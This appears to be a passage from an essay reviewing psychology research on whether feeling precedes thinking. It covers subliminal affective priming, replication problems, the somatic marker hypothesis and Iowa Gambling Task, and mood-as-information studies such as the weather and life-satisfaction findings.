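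The ability was also crude, since people in an earlier experiment of Murphy's could tell hidden happy faces from angry, fearful, disgusted and sad ones but could not tell the four negative expressions apart. Murphy and Zajonc inferred that specific emotions such as fear may need some kind of appraisal. This agrees with much of what Lazarus argued about emotion and is still consistent with Zajonc's claim about affect.

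Murphy and Zajonc also cited patients with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise familiar faces after brain damage. These patients' skin conductance still rises when they see someone they used to know. Murphy and Zajonc called this an affective reaction without conscious recognition, which seems right. But the patient's brain must still have distinguished the familiar face from a stranger's, and that could well count as unconscious recognition.

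### Discounting the effect

According to the feelings-as-information model of Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people consult their feelings when they make a judgement and ignore feelings they think are irrelevant. Someone who learns that their good mood comes from the weather, for example, may stop treating it as a sign that their life is going well. If a hidden smile works by arousing a faint pleasant feeling, people should be able to discount that feeling in the same way. In Zajonc's theory, early affect is automatic and separate from reasoning, so people should not be able to discount it.

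In *Subliminal affective priming resists attributional interventions*, Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz (1997) tested the two predictions against each other. In two experiments, they gave people a reason to distrust their feelings, but hidden primes still shifted people's judgements. Sherman and Kim (2002) cite a similar result by Edwards, in which the effect of a hidden face persisted despite a description of the ideograph's good or bad features.

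This result is stronger evidence against the feelings-as-information model than for Zajonc's. Participants in the 1997 experiments reported no feelings in response to the primes, so they may have had nothing to discount. A prime that made the idea "good" slightly more accessible, without arousing any affect, would have been equally hard to correct for. The effect was also not completely automatic, because it depended on the instructions participants received.

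### Replications and stricter checks

Other researchers had trouble repeating the reversal. In 1998 a Japanese team ran a similar experiment with 34 people and found strong priming from visible faces and none from hidden ones. Their second experiment, with 45 people, suggested that awareness of the primes was the deciding factor. In 2001 Rainer Banse found a third pattern, in which clearly visible faces shifted judgements towards their own valence and barely visible ones shifted them the other way.

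The affect misattribution procedure is also hard to reconcile with Murphy and Zajonc's results, because it gets large effects from primes people can easily see. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) points out that researchers have shown little interest in this discrepancy, and suggests that questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, may have produced the 1993 results. That is possible, but the experiments also differ in timing and instructions. The argument from the reversal depended on the claim that visible faces don't prime judgements of ideographs, and that claim is no longer tenable.

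In *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015), Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues thought that earlier research on hidden priming had relied too much on brief exposures, since a picture that one person misses may be visible to another, or to the same person a minute later. They therefore asked some participants after every trial whether they had seen nothing, a glimpse, some features or the whole picture.

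In their first experiment, people saw masked pictures of animals and food. In one part they judged whether each picture was pleasant or unpleasant, and in another whether it showed an animal or an object. At 10 milliseconds they did slightly better than chance on both questions, at 53 and 54 per cent. But they reported having seen something on almost half of these trials, so the short exposure does not by itself show that the affect was unconscious. When they reported seeing nothing, their accuracy was 51 per cent for pleasantness and 50 per cent for telling animals from objects.

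The trials in which people glimpsed the picture are more relevant to Zajonc's hypothesis, because it claims only that affect can occur without recognition, not without any visual experience. In a later experiment with 16 people, those who had caught only a glimpse could say what kind of thing the picture showed more often than chance, but could not reliably say whether it was pleasant. If people processed crude affective information first, the results should have been the reverse.

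They then tested priming, with animals and food in one experiment and fearful and happy faces in another. Primes shown for 80 milliseconds affected how fast people judged the next picture, but primes shown for 10 milliseconds had no significant effect. There was also no priming on trials where people reported seeing nothing. But only eight people in each group rated their awareness of the primes, so a small unconscious effect could easily have gone undetected. The task also differed from Murphy and Zajonc's, because people had to categorise clear pictures quickly instead of rating ambiguous ones.

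Sorting trials by awareness also has a drawback. The trials where people see nothing are probably those where the least information reached the brain, and an unconscious process would need some information too. But this can't save the claim that hidden affective information gets through when other information doesn't, because neither kind got through.

Lähteenmäki and colleagues also combined the results of earlier masking studies. The average effect was large, equivalent to a correlation of .55, and effects were larger where the checks on awareness were weaker, though that trend was only just significant (*p* = .048). A correlation of .55 is very high for pictures that people can hardly see, so selective publication may also have inflated the average.

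### Choosing unaware people with a noisy test

Murphy and Zajonc kept everyone in their analysis. Experimenters can instead test each person and drop those who seem able to see the primes. This stricter-sounding method can create the appearance of unconscious priming, because a short test is an unreliable measure of what one person can see.

Suppose 1,000 people take a 12-trial test. Half of them see nothing and choose correctly 50 per cent of the time. The other half see a little and choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, as people did with smiles and scowls in Murphy and Zajonc's sixth experiment. The experimenter keeps everyone who scores 6 or less.

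| | People who see nothing | People who see a little |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of scoring 6 or less | 61% | 33% |
| Number kept | 306 | 167 |
| Their average score | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Expected average if they took the test again | 6.0 | 7.2 |

More than a third of the people the experimenter keeps can see the primes a little, but scored badly because they were unlucky. The whole group averages about 5.0 out of 12, which looks like excellent evidence that they can't see the primes. In a second test, they would average about 6.4.

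Now suppose that hidden faces have no effect on people who see nothing, but shift the ratings of those who see a little by 0.6 of a point. The supposedly unaware group will show an average shift of about 0.2. With enough participants, that shift will be statistically significant, even though the faces influenced only people who could partly see them.

A longer test reduces the problem. With 120 trials and a cut-off of 60, the experimenter would keep about 268 of the people who see nothing and only about 8 of the others.

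### Attitudes learned without awareness

The same problem affects research on whether people can start to like something without knowing why. In evaluative conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly shows something neutral together with something good or bad, and people come to like or dislike the neutral thing accordingly. In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported that this can happen without people noticing the pairing.

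In their procedure, people watch a stream of words and pictures and press a key whenever a particular cartoon creature appears. Among the items they can ignore, one creature always appears beside pleasant words and pictures, and another beside unpleasant ones. Afterwards people say which creatures they prefer and answer questions about what they noticed. Nothing is hidden, so the procedure can't show that people like a creature without recognising it, but it bears on the related claim that people can like something without knowing why.

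Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the study with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Olson and Fazio advised on the design, and Olson's laboratory took part. The researchers registered four criteria for counting someone as aware. The original criterion excluded only people who correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions. The second excluded anyone who mentioned any systematic pairing, and the third and fourth used more direct questions.

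| Criterion | People counted as unaware | Effect among them (standard deviations) | Effect among the aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Any pairing mentioned | 1,007 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Said that pairings occurred | 755 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Also identified them correctly | 1,060 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Among people counted as unaware, only the effect under the original criterion was significant. The four effects did not differ reliably from one another, so the results don't prove that the effect under the original criterion came from people who had noticed something, though the arithmetic fits that explanation. About 330 of the people counted as unaware under the original criterion had mentioned some kind of pairing. If the effect was 0.33 in these people, as it was among everyone who mentioned a pairing, and 0.05 in the other 1,007, the average for the whole group would be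 0.12.

The questions came after the task, so they measured what people remembered, not what they had noticed. A person may notice a pairing, come to like the creature and then forget the reason. The opposite error is also possible. Someone who likes a creature may therefore guess that it appeared with pleasant words, and would count as aware under the strictest questions even if the learning had been unconscious.

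The effect is very small. Moran and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need 547 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, and 8,723 for an effect of 0.03. They estimate that the original study had a 13 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. *Unaware attitude formation in the surveillance task*, a reanalysis of the same data, describes the replication's evidence for learning without awareness as weak.

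### Patients with temporal-lobe surgery

There is still some positive evidence for hidden affective priming. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) list several lines of research in which hidden facial expressions influenced both judgements and the body. In the most interesting recent experiment, Sato, Usui and colleagues (2024, *Impairment of unconscious emotional processing after unilateral medial temporal structure resection*) tested 16 people whose epilepsy surgery had removed the amygdala and nearby tissue on one side of the brain.

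Each half of the brain mainly receives what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Sato and colleagues could therefore send a hidden face mostly to the intact or the operated side of the same patient's brain. They showed a fearful or happy expression for 30 milliseconds on one side of the screen and masked it with a scrambled face. The patients then rated how positive or negative a neutral face looked.

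Neutral faces got better ratings after hidden happy faces than after hidden fearful ones. The difference was clear when the hidden face went to the intact side (*p* < .001) and not quite significant when it went to the operated side (*p* = .085). The evidence that the first difference was larger than the second, which is the comparison that matters, was weak. The *p*-value was .049 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would have been about .10 on a two-tailed test.

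The operations also removed part of the hippocampus and, in nine patients, part of the outer temporal lobe, so the damage to the amygdala may not have caused the difference. When the patients rated expressions they could see clearly, their ratings were not significantly worse on the operated side.

Sato and colleagues present this as support for affective primacy. The patients said afterwards that they had not noticed the hidden faces, and in a recognition test they picked the right face only 47 per cent of the time. But the two faces in that test had the same expression, so, like Murphy and Zajonc's test, it could not show whether people had detected the expression. Thirty milliseconds is also fairly long. Lähteenmäki and colleagues found that people saw at least a glimpse of a masked face on about 95 per cent of trials at 40 milliseconds and on 9 per cent at 10, although they showed the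 faces in the centre of the screen, where vision is sharpest.

Sato and colleagues also cite an experiment in which hidden facial expressions changed how much of a fruit-flavoured drink people consumed but not how they said they felt. If that result is reliable, a hidden face can influence what someone does without producing a feeling they can report. This would be consistent with Zajonc's position, since he never required affect to be conscious, but it would fit less well with the view that people literally feel before they think.

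### Individually adjusted faces and the order of feeling

Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I*, tried to make faces invisible by adjusting the exposure time for each person. In a first session, 282 people saw masked faces and blurs for about 7, 14 or 21 milliseconds and said each time whether they had seen a face. A week later, each person saw angry, fearful, happy, sad and neutral faces, each kind shown for the time at which that person had been unable to tell it from a blur.

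Participants' skin conductance, heart rate, facial movements and ratings did not differ detectably between the expressions on the faces. A Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect, favoured no difference.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers chose the exposure at which people said "yes" to half of the faces. A person who does that but hardly ever says "yes" to a blur isn't guessing, and has clearly seen some of the faces. At these exposures people did react, but only when they thought they had seen a face, even if it had really been a blur, so believing that a face was there seems to have been enough to cause the reaction.

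Tsikandilakis and colleagues say they have disproved the idea that invisible stimuli can affect the body or behaviour. The results do count against it, but the individual adjustment was imprecise. It used about 20 faces of each kind at each exposure, and the share of 20 faces that a person reports seeing has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. The null result also applies only to faces that people could not detect at all, so Zajonc's hypothesis would survive if affect began at a slightly longer exposure, when people can tell that something is there but not what it is.

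In a second experiment, another 282 people saw faces for a full second. The researchers then showed them a labelled timeline of the trial and asked, on some trials, when they had first "physiologically" experienced what type of image it was and, on others, when they had first become consciously aware of this. About 78 per cent of answers to the first question were "at stimulus onset", and about 78 per cent of answers to the second were "during the stimulus presentation". Tsikandilakis and colleagues conclude that people feel first and consider afterwards.

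The published figures can't all be right. Each person answered the first question 12 times for each type of face, so the share of their answers that went to any one option had to be a multiple of one-twelfth, or about 8.3 per cent. If an option averages 3.5 per cent, the standard deviation of these shares must be at least 4 points, but the paper gives 0.7 for one such option. Standard deviations this small are also why the paper reports a difference of about 29 standard deviations, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

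Even if the figures were correct, the answers would be poor evidence about timing. A bodily reaction to a face can't begin the instant the face appears, because the signal has to travel from the eye to the brain and then to the body. People who answered "at stimulus onset" therefore can't have been reporting when their body reacted. They may have been relying on the common belief that gut reactions come first, and a question that separates bodily experience from conscious awareness could easily bring that belief to mind. Tsikandilakis and colleagues themselves recommend replacing the timeline with brain recordings.

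At best, self-reports can test Wundt's version of the claim, which concerns the order in which feelings and ideas enter awareness. A person might truthfully report feeling uneasy before knowing that a face was angry, even if their brain had already identified the anger.

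## Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task, from 1994

At best, a hidden smile makes people like an ideograph a little more. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist at the University of Iowa, thought feelings had a far more important role, steering people away from bad decisions, sometimes before they know the decisions are bad. In the 1990s Damasio and Antoine Bechara tested this with a card game that many researchers have since used to study decision-making.

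### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The idea came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes people who had been intelligent and successful before the damage but afterwards struggled to plan a working day or choose suitable friends. Their decisions lost them money and social standing and hurt their families. Their IQ, language, logic and memory for facts remained normal.

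In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) describe one such patient, E.V.R., who often decided against his own interests and did not learn from the results. Yet he scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out a sorting rule and notice when it changes. When somebody described social problems to him, he could also solve them about as well as healthy people.

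Damasio noticed that these patients showed little emotion in situations that normally arouse it. To test this, his team showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain had a skin conductance response to the disturbing pictures, but the ventromedial patients did not. A loud noise or a deep breath still made them sweat normally, so their sweat glands worked and what they lacked was a response to the meaning of the pictures.

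The lack of emotion and the bad decisions could have been separate results of the same injury. Damasio thought the lack of emotion caused the bad decisions, and proposed a mechanism.

### From past outcome to present choice

Damasio called the proposal the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. According to the hypothesis, this affects his later decisions as follows:

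1. The loss upsets him, and his body reacts.
2. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. Another charming acquaintance asks for a loan. The man recalls relevant facts, and at about the same time the stored link reactivates the bodily state.
4. The areas of his brain that sense the body register the change while he is imagining the loan, which marks the loan as bad.
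5. He refuses, or at least thinks harder before agreeing.

The marker can be a conscious gut feeling or work unnoticed. Damasio thought that its main benefit was to narrow the options. Someone who had to compare every possible outcome by logic alone would decide slowly and often badly, as the patients did.

The body does not always have to react. In what Damasio called the "as if" loop, the prefrontal cortex signals directly to the brain's body-sensing areas, which respond as if the heart had sped up. He suspected that people use this shortcut more often than the loop through the body. The hypothesis keeps James's idea that emotion involves sensing the body, but allows the brain to simulate the bodily change.

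In this account the brain has to categorise the situation before it can reactivate the link, so this kind of somatic marker depends on recognition. Damasio proposed a simpler network, much like LeDoux's low road, for things like a startling noise. For complicated choices, the marker could precede only the later knowledge of which option is better and why.

### The four decks

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins a fixed sum, but some also carry a penalty. The player tries to make as much money as possible and does not know that the game will end after 100 cards.

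| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | Five, of $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | 10 × $50 = $500 | Five, of $25 to $75, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | 10 × $50 = $500 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

A card from A or B therefore loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D gains $25. Someone who chose at random would roughly break even. These averages are hard to work out while playing. Bechara and Damasio asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to keep track aloud, and none could calculate what each deck was worth.

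In 1994, Bechara and colleagues compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people. Healthy players tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients began in the same way but kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played normally. E.V.R. played again a month later, the day after that, and then six months later. He did no better, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

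The patients might simply have been greedy for $100 wins, so the researchers made another version of the game with the penalties up front and the rewards delayed. The patients again seemed to be guided by the immediate result, which was now the penalty. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future.

### Sweating before the choice

The researchers then measured skin conductance in the few seconds before each choice. Healthy players came to sweat more before taking a card from A or B than from C or D. The patients sweated when they lost money but showed no such response before choosing. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025) report in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* that patients with damage to the amygdala did not sweat even when they won or lost, and that they also played badly.

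Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tried to find out which came first, the sweating or the knowledge. They stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They divided the game into four periods according to the answers:

| Period | Began on average at | What healthy players knew |
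|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | Start | They had not yet lost any money |
| Pre-hunch | Card 10 | They could not say which decks were good |
| Hunch | Card 50 | They suspected that A and B were riskier |
| Conceptual | Card 80 | They could explain which decks were bad and why |

Bechara and colleagues reported that in the pre-hunch period, healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks and began to prefer the good ones. According to the Seattle Times' news report on the experiment, *Study* (1997), seven of the ten healthy players reached the conceptual period, and the other three still chose well. Several patients also reached the conceptual period and knew which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them and did not sweat beforehand.

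The experiment was meant to support two claims. The first is that bodily signals help people choose well, so that without them "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior". The patients who understood the game and still lost are evidence for this claim. The second is that the signals guide people before they know which option is better. The evidence for this comes from the pre-hunch period and is weak, because neither healthy players' preference for the good decks nor the difference in sweating was statistically significant in that period.

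The differences were clear from about card 50, but by then players were already saying that decks A and B seemed riskier. At that stage they had made good choices before they could explain them, which is a much weaker claim than that they had made good choices before they knew anything. It is also further from Zajonc's claim than the title suggests, because the four decks look alike and a player has to keep track of which is which to become wary of one.

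### Asking better questions

Damasio recognized in 1996 that players might sweat because they had already worked out that some decks were bad. He thought this less plausible, partly because when the sweating began, players said they had no idea which decks were good. But people asked a vague question may not mention everything they know, especially if they are still unsure of it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half rated each deck, said which one they would choose if they could use only one from then on, and estimated what it would pay. They also estimated each deck's usual win, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and the average penalty.

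These last three answers show whether a player knows enough to choose well even without having done the sum. If someone says that deck A pays $100 and that five cards in ten carry a penalty averaging $250, the expected result per card is

$100 − (5/10 × $250) = −$25.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Deck B pays $100 nine times before the first loss of $1,250, so a player who chooses it early is responding sensibly to the results so far. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best up to then.

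When asked the detailed questions, most players could identify a good deck at card 20, when the questioning began, and at every later stage. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. The two main exceptions were a player who seemed to be choosing at random and one who gave the wrong figures but could describe in words why some decks were better.

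Players who were asked the original questions gave much the same results as in 1997, so the difference probably came from the questions. The detailed questions might have taught people to think about the decks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many good cards they chose.

The students could report their knowledge when asked, but this doesn't prove that they used it to choose. Maia and McClelland acknowledge this, and claim only that healthy people's behaviour can be explained without an unconscious signal. They did not measure skin conductance, so they could not compare when the skin response and the knowledge appeared in the same people. Neither team questioned players before card 20, by which time the players had seen a fifth of the cards.

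### The reply from Iowa

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, called the new findings fascinating but denied that they undermined the hypothesis. They said its central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person also has conscious knowledge, and its main support had always been patients who knew what to do and failed to do it. They added that healthy people who knew the best strategy didn't always follow it either, which again showed that knowledge is not enough to ensure good choices.

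This is a reasonable defence of the claim that feelings help people decide, but it gives little support to the Iowa team's earlier claim that feelings come before knowledge. According to its abstract, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* investigated whether "overt reasoning is preceded by a nonconscious biasing step".

Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the healthy players' lapses more simply, arguing that someone who is not yet certain which deck is best should sometimes try the others to learn more about them. They also reanalysed their data and found that by card 50, at least 80 per cent of players knew on every measure that the $50 decks were better in the long run. Since the 1997 experiment had no significant evidence of extra sweating before about that point, that knowledge could have caused the sweating.

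Bechara and colleagues had asked why, in that case, patients who understood the game did not sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that the damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both the sweat glands and behaviour. The patients would then know that deck A was bad but neither sweat nor avoid it. This explanation fits the results as well as Damasio's does, so the sweating may be a side effect that plays no part in the choice.

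One way to separate the explanations is to give players something else to remember during the game. If unconscious markers guide their choices, they should still play well. Singh (2024), in *Bittersweet memories and somatic marker hypothesis*, cites experiments by Hinson and colleagues in which a heavier load on working memory interfered with somatic markers and made people's decisions worse. This suggests that the markers depend on working memory, although distraction might also stop players from noticing their losses.

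### Trouble changing course

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation of why the patients play badly. The $100 decks look better at first, most obviously deck B with its nine straight wins. To do well, players have to overcome a preference they learned early in the game. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and people with ventromedial damage are bad at it even in very simple tasks. In an earlier study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in nearby areas learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. When the rule switched, they could say that it had changed but kept responding in the old way.

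Fellows and Farah tested the idea by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, while keeping the average payoffs the same. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

If the patients' problem is a lack of somatic markers, they should have done badly in this version too, because decks A and B still lost money. The result also casts doubt on the idea that they ignore the future. As Maia and McClelland point out, players receive each card's penalty as soon as they turn the card over, so the penalties aren't really delayed. Reversal learning may also explain the results of the version with the penalties up front, in which players had to overcome a bad first impression.

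Bechara and colleagues replied that people need a "stop" signal to abandon a habit, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also pointed out that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner. This is a fair objection to the idea that the patients are simply stuck on their first preference. But if markers are needed only for abandoning a habit, the hypothesis covers much less than Damasio first proposed.

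Neither side has fully explained why someone can say that a deck is bad and then choose it. Calling this a failure of reversal learning describes the problem more precisely but doesn't explain its cause. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for working memory, can also do badly at the game, so a low score does not by itself indicate a lack of emotion.

### What the skin response measures

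Even in healthy people, the sweating before choosing from decks A and B may have been a response to the large sums at stake, not a sign that they expected to lose. In the original game, these bad decks also have the most variable payoffs. The standard deviation for a single card is $375 for deck B and $75 for deck D.

In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues altered the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and still chose them more often. The Iowa team suggested that the sweating reflected a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the new version. That is possible, but a player can't use a signal that rises before both good and bad choices to decide between them. Some other bodily change would have to distinguish the two, and by 2004 the team had not produced evidence of one.

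The startle reflex could help here because people blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant and less hard while looking at something pleasant. In *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025) had 42 students play the game, then measured their blinks at bursts of noise while they looked at pictures. The better players had weaker startle reflexes, with correlations of −.31 to −.39. But this held for pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures alike, and the researchers did not measure startle before players chose a card. The study suggests that calmer or happier people may play better, but it does not show that they had learned a bodily signal for each deck.

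The original difference in sweating has also proved less reliable than it seemed. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* (Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses, by Simonovic and colleagues (2019) and by Xu and Huang (2020), which found that people do sweat more before choosing from the bad decks. But the effect is fairly small, varies between studies, and may be exaggerated by selective publication.

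Priolo and colleagues found no such difference themselves, even among people playing the standard game. Their players still learned to choose the good decks, so learning does not seem to require a detectable rise in sweating. Equipment problems spoiled some recordings, so the analysis of sweating covered only 94 people across the three versions of the game. Players also had to think for five seconds before every choice, which may have encouraged them to reason instead of relying on a feeling.

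### Whether the signal has to pass through the body

Edmund Rolls raises a more basic objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He argues that the brain first analyses a stimulus, then works out whether it is rewarding or punishing, and only then produces an emotional state. If he is right, a player's palms can't sweat at deck B until the brain has registered that deck B is bad, so the sweating can't be how the brain finds this out.

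Rolls had earlier argued that it would be inefficient to send this information out to the body and read it back before acting. Cannon had made a similar objection to James. The ventromedial cortex also connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. Damage to the part of the striatum that receives these connections impairs reversal learning too, so the direct route may be enough.

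Damasio could accept most of this. In his theory, the prefrontal cortex already stores the link between the situation and the bodily state, and the marker applies that stored value to the decision. It might do so, for instance, by keeping a person's attention on the risk. But in that case the marker conveys an evaluation that the brain has already made.

Like Lazarus, Rolls puts evaluation before emotion and allows it to be unconscious. His account does not imply that a person must always identify the object first. Rolls counts pain and sweet tastes as unlearned punishers and rewards, and a brain could presumably register pain as bad or sweetness as good without knowing the cause. In the card game, however, the value belongs to a particular deck, and the player must have learned it.

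Patients who get little feedback from their bodies offer a more direct test. In 2001 North and O'Carroll gave the task to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck and found no impairment. In 2004 Heims and colleagues found that people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves through which the brain controls heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, also performed normally.

These results make it unlikely that people need the full bodily loop to play well. They don't rule it out, because a spinal injury leaves some routes open, including the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. The "as if" loop is an even better defence, because with it the brain doesn't need the body.

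That defence makes the hypothesis much harder to test. A bodily reaction before a good choice fits the hypothesis because the bodily loop was working, but the absence of a reaction fits too, because the brain may have simulated it. Measurements of sweat can't distinguish Damasio's account from Rolls's. To do that, researchers would have to show that good decisions depend on the body-sensing areas of the cortex and not just on a direct signal to the striatum.

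### Healthy people who choose badly

Many healthy people do not learn to avoid decks A and B, although the original argument also assumed that they do. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which healthy people chose deck B about as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. The two decks have very different long-term results, but each has only one penalty in every ten cards. Many players apparently care more about how often they lose than about how much.

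This fits poorly with the somatic marker hypothesis, because a loss of $1,250 should produce a strong warning signal. One could reply that a single bad experience among nine wins produces only a weak marker. But unless the theory specifies in advance how frequency and size combine, it can explain a preference for any deck.

A much simpler rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss, accounts for some of this behaviour. Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that a model using this rule fitted people's choices better than one standard model in which players gradually learn what each deck is worth. A player following the rule needs to remember only the last card, and would stay with B and D equally, since both usually win.

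In Miranda and colleagues' study of healthy psychology undergraduates, the less successful half averaged about 60 cards from the bad decks and 40 from the good ones, and their scores hardly changed over the game. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks somatic markers, even if patients as a group score lower than healthy people.

EEG recordings of brain activity may eventually show more clearly how players evaluate a deck, choose and respond to the result, because they can separate these stages far better than skin conductance can. To make this possible, some researchers have changed the game so that the computer offers one deck at a time and the player accepts or declines it. The results so far are inconsistent, and those in the studies Latibeaudiere and colleagues list differ even on whether wins or losses produce the larger early brain response.

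### Feelings that help and feelings that mislead

Better evidence that feelings influence choices comes from experiments that provoke a feeling during the game. In 2014 Andre Pittig and colleagues put pictures of spiders on some of the decks. People with a spider phobia avoided those decks whether they were good or bad. They won more when the pictures were on the bad decks and less when the pictures were on the good ones.

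Priolo and colleagues tried the same thing with a disgusting picture and people who had no relevant phobia. When the picture appeared after cards from the good decks, players chose those decks less often than people in the standard game did, but only during the first 20 cards. When it appeared after cards from the bad decks, it made no detectable difference. The early effect was barely significant in each of the first two blocks of ten cards (*p* = .039 and .045), and these were two of 20 such comparisons, so the result needs replicating. But the researchers had predicted it, and it makes sense that disgust would influence people most when they know least about the decks. Psychologists who study the affect heuristic make a similar argument about judgements of risk.

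Singh found a link between feelings and choices by using memories rather than pictures on the decks. In an experiment with 137 students, those who recalled an unhappy decision and then a happy one chose more cards from the decks that paid off in the long run than those who recalled them in the opposite order. Singh suggests that controlling emotions helps people give up quick rewards. The benefit would then depend partly on cognitive control, which is almost the opposite of a feeling that guides people before they think.

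The Iowa team acknowledged that feelings can make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues note that in some tasks, patients with ventromedial damage make better choices than healthy people because they lack normal emotional reactions. Fear of losing can stop a healthy person from taking a worthwhile risk.

So feelings can improve or worsen choices. But the people in these experiments could see the spider or the disgusting picture and knew what it was, so we can't tell from their reactions whether affect can arise before recognition.

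## Feelings in judgements of risk and morality, from 2000

Zajonc meant affective primacy to apply to everyday decisions as well as to octagons and ideographs. In 1980 he wrote that people buy the cars they like and take the jobs they find attractive, and then think of reasons to justify the choice. Around 2000, psychologists began to apply this idea to more important judgements, such as whether nuclear power is dangerous and whether an act is wrong. People in these studies know what they are judging, so the results can't show whether affect depends on recognition. They bear on whether a feeling comes before any reasoning, and on how much it affects the final judgement.

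### Mood and the weather

The feelings-as-information model dates from two experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they recall that Schwarz had heard Zajonc present affective primacy in a talk at Mannheim, but thought it lacked a detailed account of how feelings affect judgement. Schwarz had also noticed that life looked better on some days than on others even when nothing important had changed.

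The usual explanation was that a good mood brings happy memories to mind, and that people judge their lives by those memories. Schwarz and Clore thought people implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and mistake their mood for the answer. They tested this by giving people another explanation for their mood. If people judge their lives by their memories, this explanation should make little difference, because the memories are still there.

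In the first experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives while sitting in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Describing a sad event made students less satisfied with their lives, but not if they could blame the room for how they felt. In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather.

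The weather study became famous, but its main result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the reported difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. The 1983 estimate came from six groups of about 14 people each. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found practically no effect, and a study of a million Americans found none.

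The American study also found no effect on unusually sunny or cloudy days, which counts against the objection that the first sunny day of spring lifts people's mood more than an average sunny day does. In the original data, moreover, the difference came from low satisfaction on rainy days that followed other rainy days. There may still be a small effect. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a Chinese study of nearly 30,000 people interviewed over eight years, which found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days, especially among people who worked outdoors.

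These surveys did not measure mood or draw anyone's attention to the weather, so they did not test whether people discount a mood once they know its cause. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could still be right. But if the weather hardly changes people's answers, there is very little influence for a question about the weather to remove.

Other evidence on mood is mixed. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports experiments that changed people's moods but had little or no effect on what they said about their work, health and personality. Judgements can also move in the opposite direction to mood. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly than people in an unpleasant room, but rated their own housing lower, presumably because it compared badly with the room.

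### Why safe things seem useful

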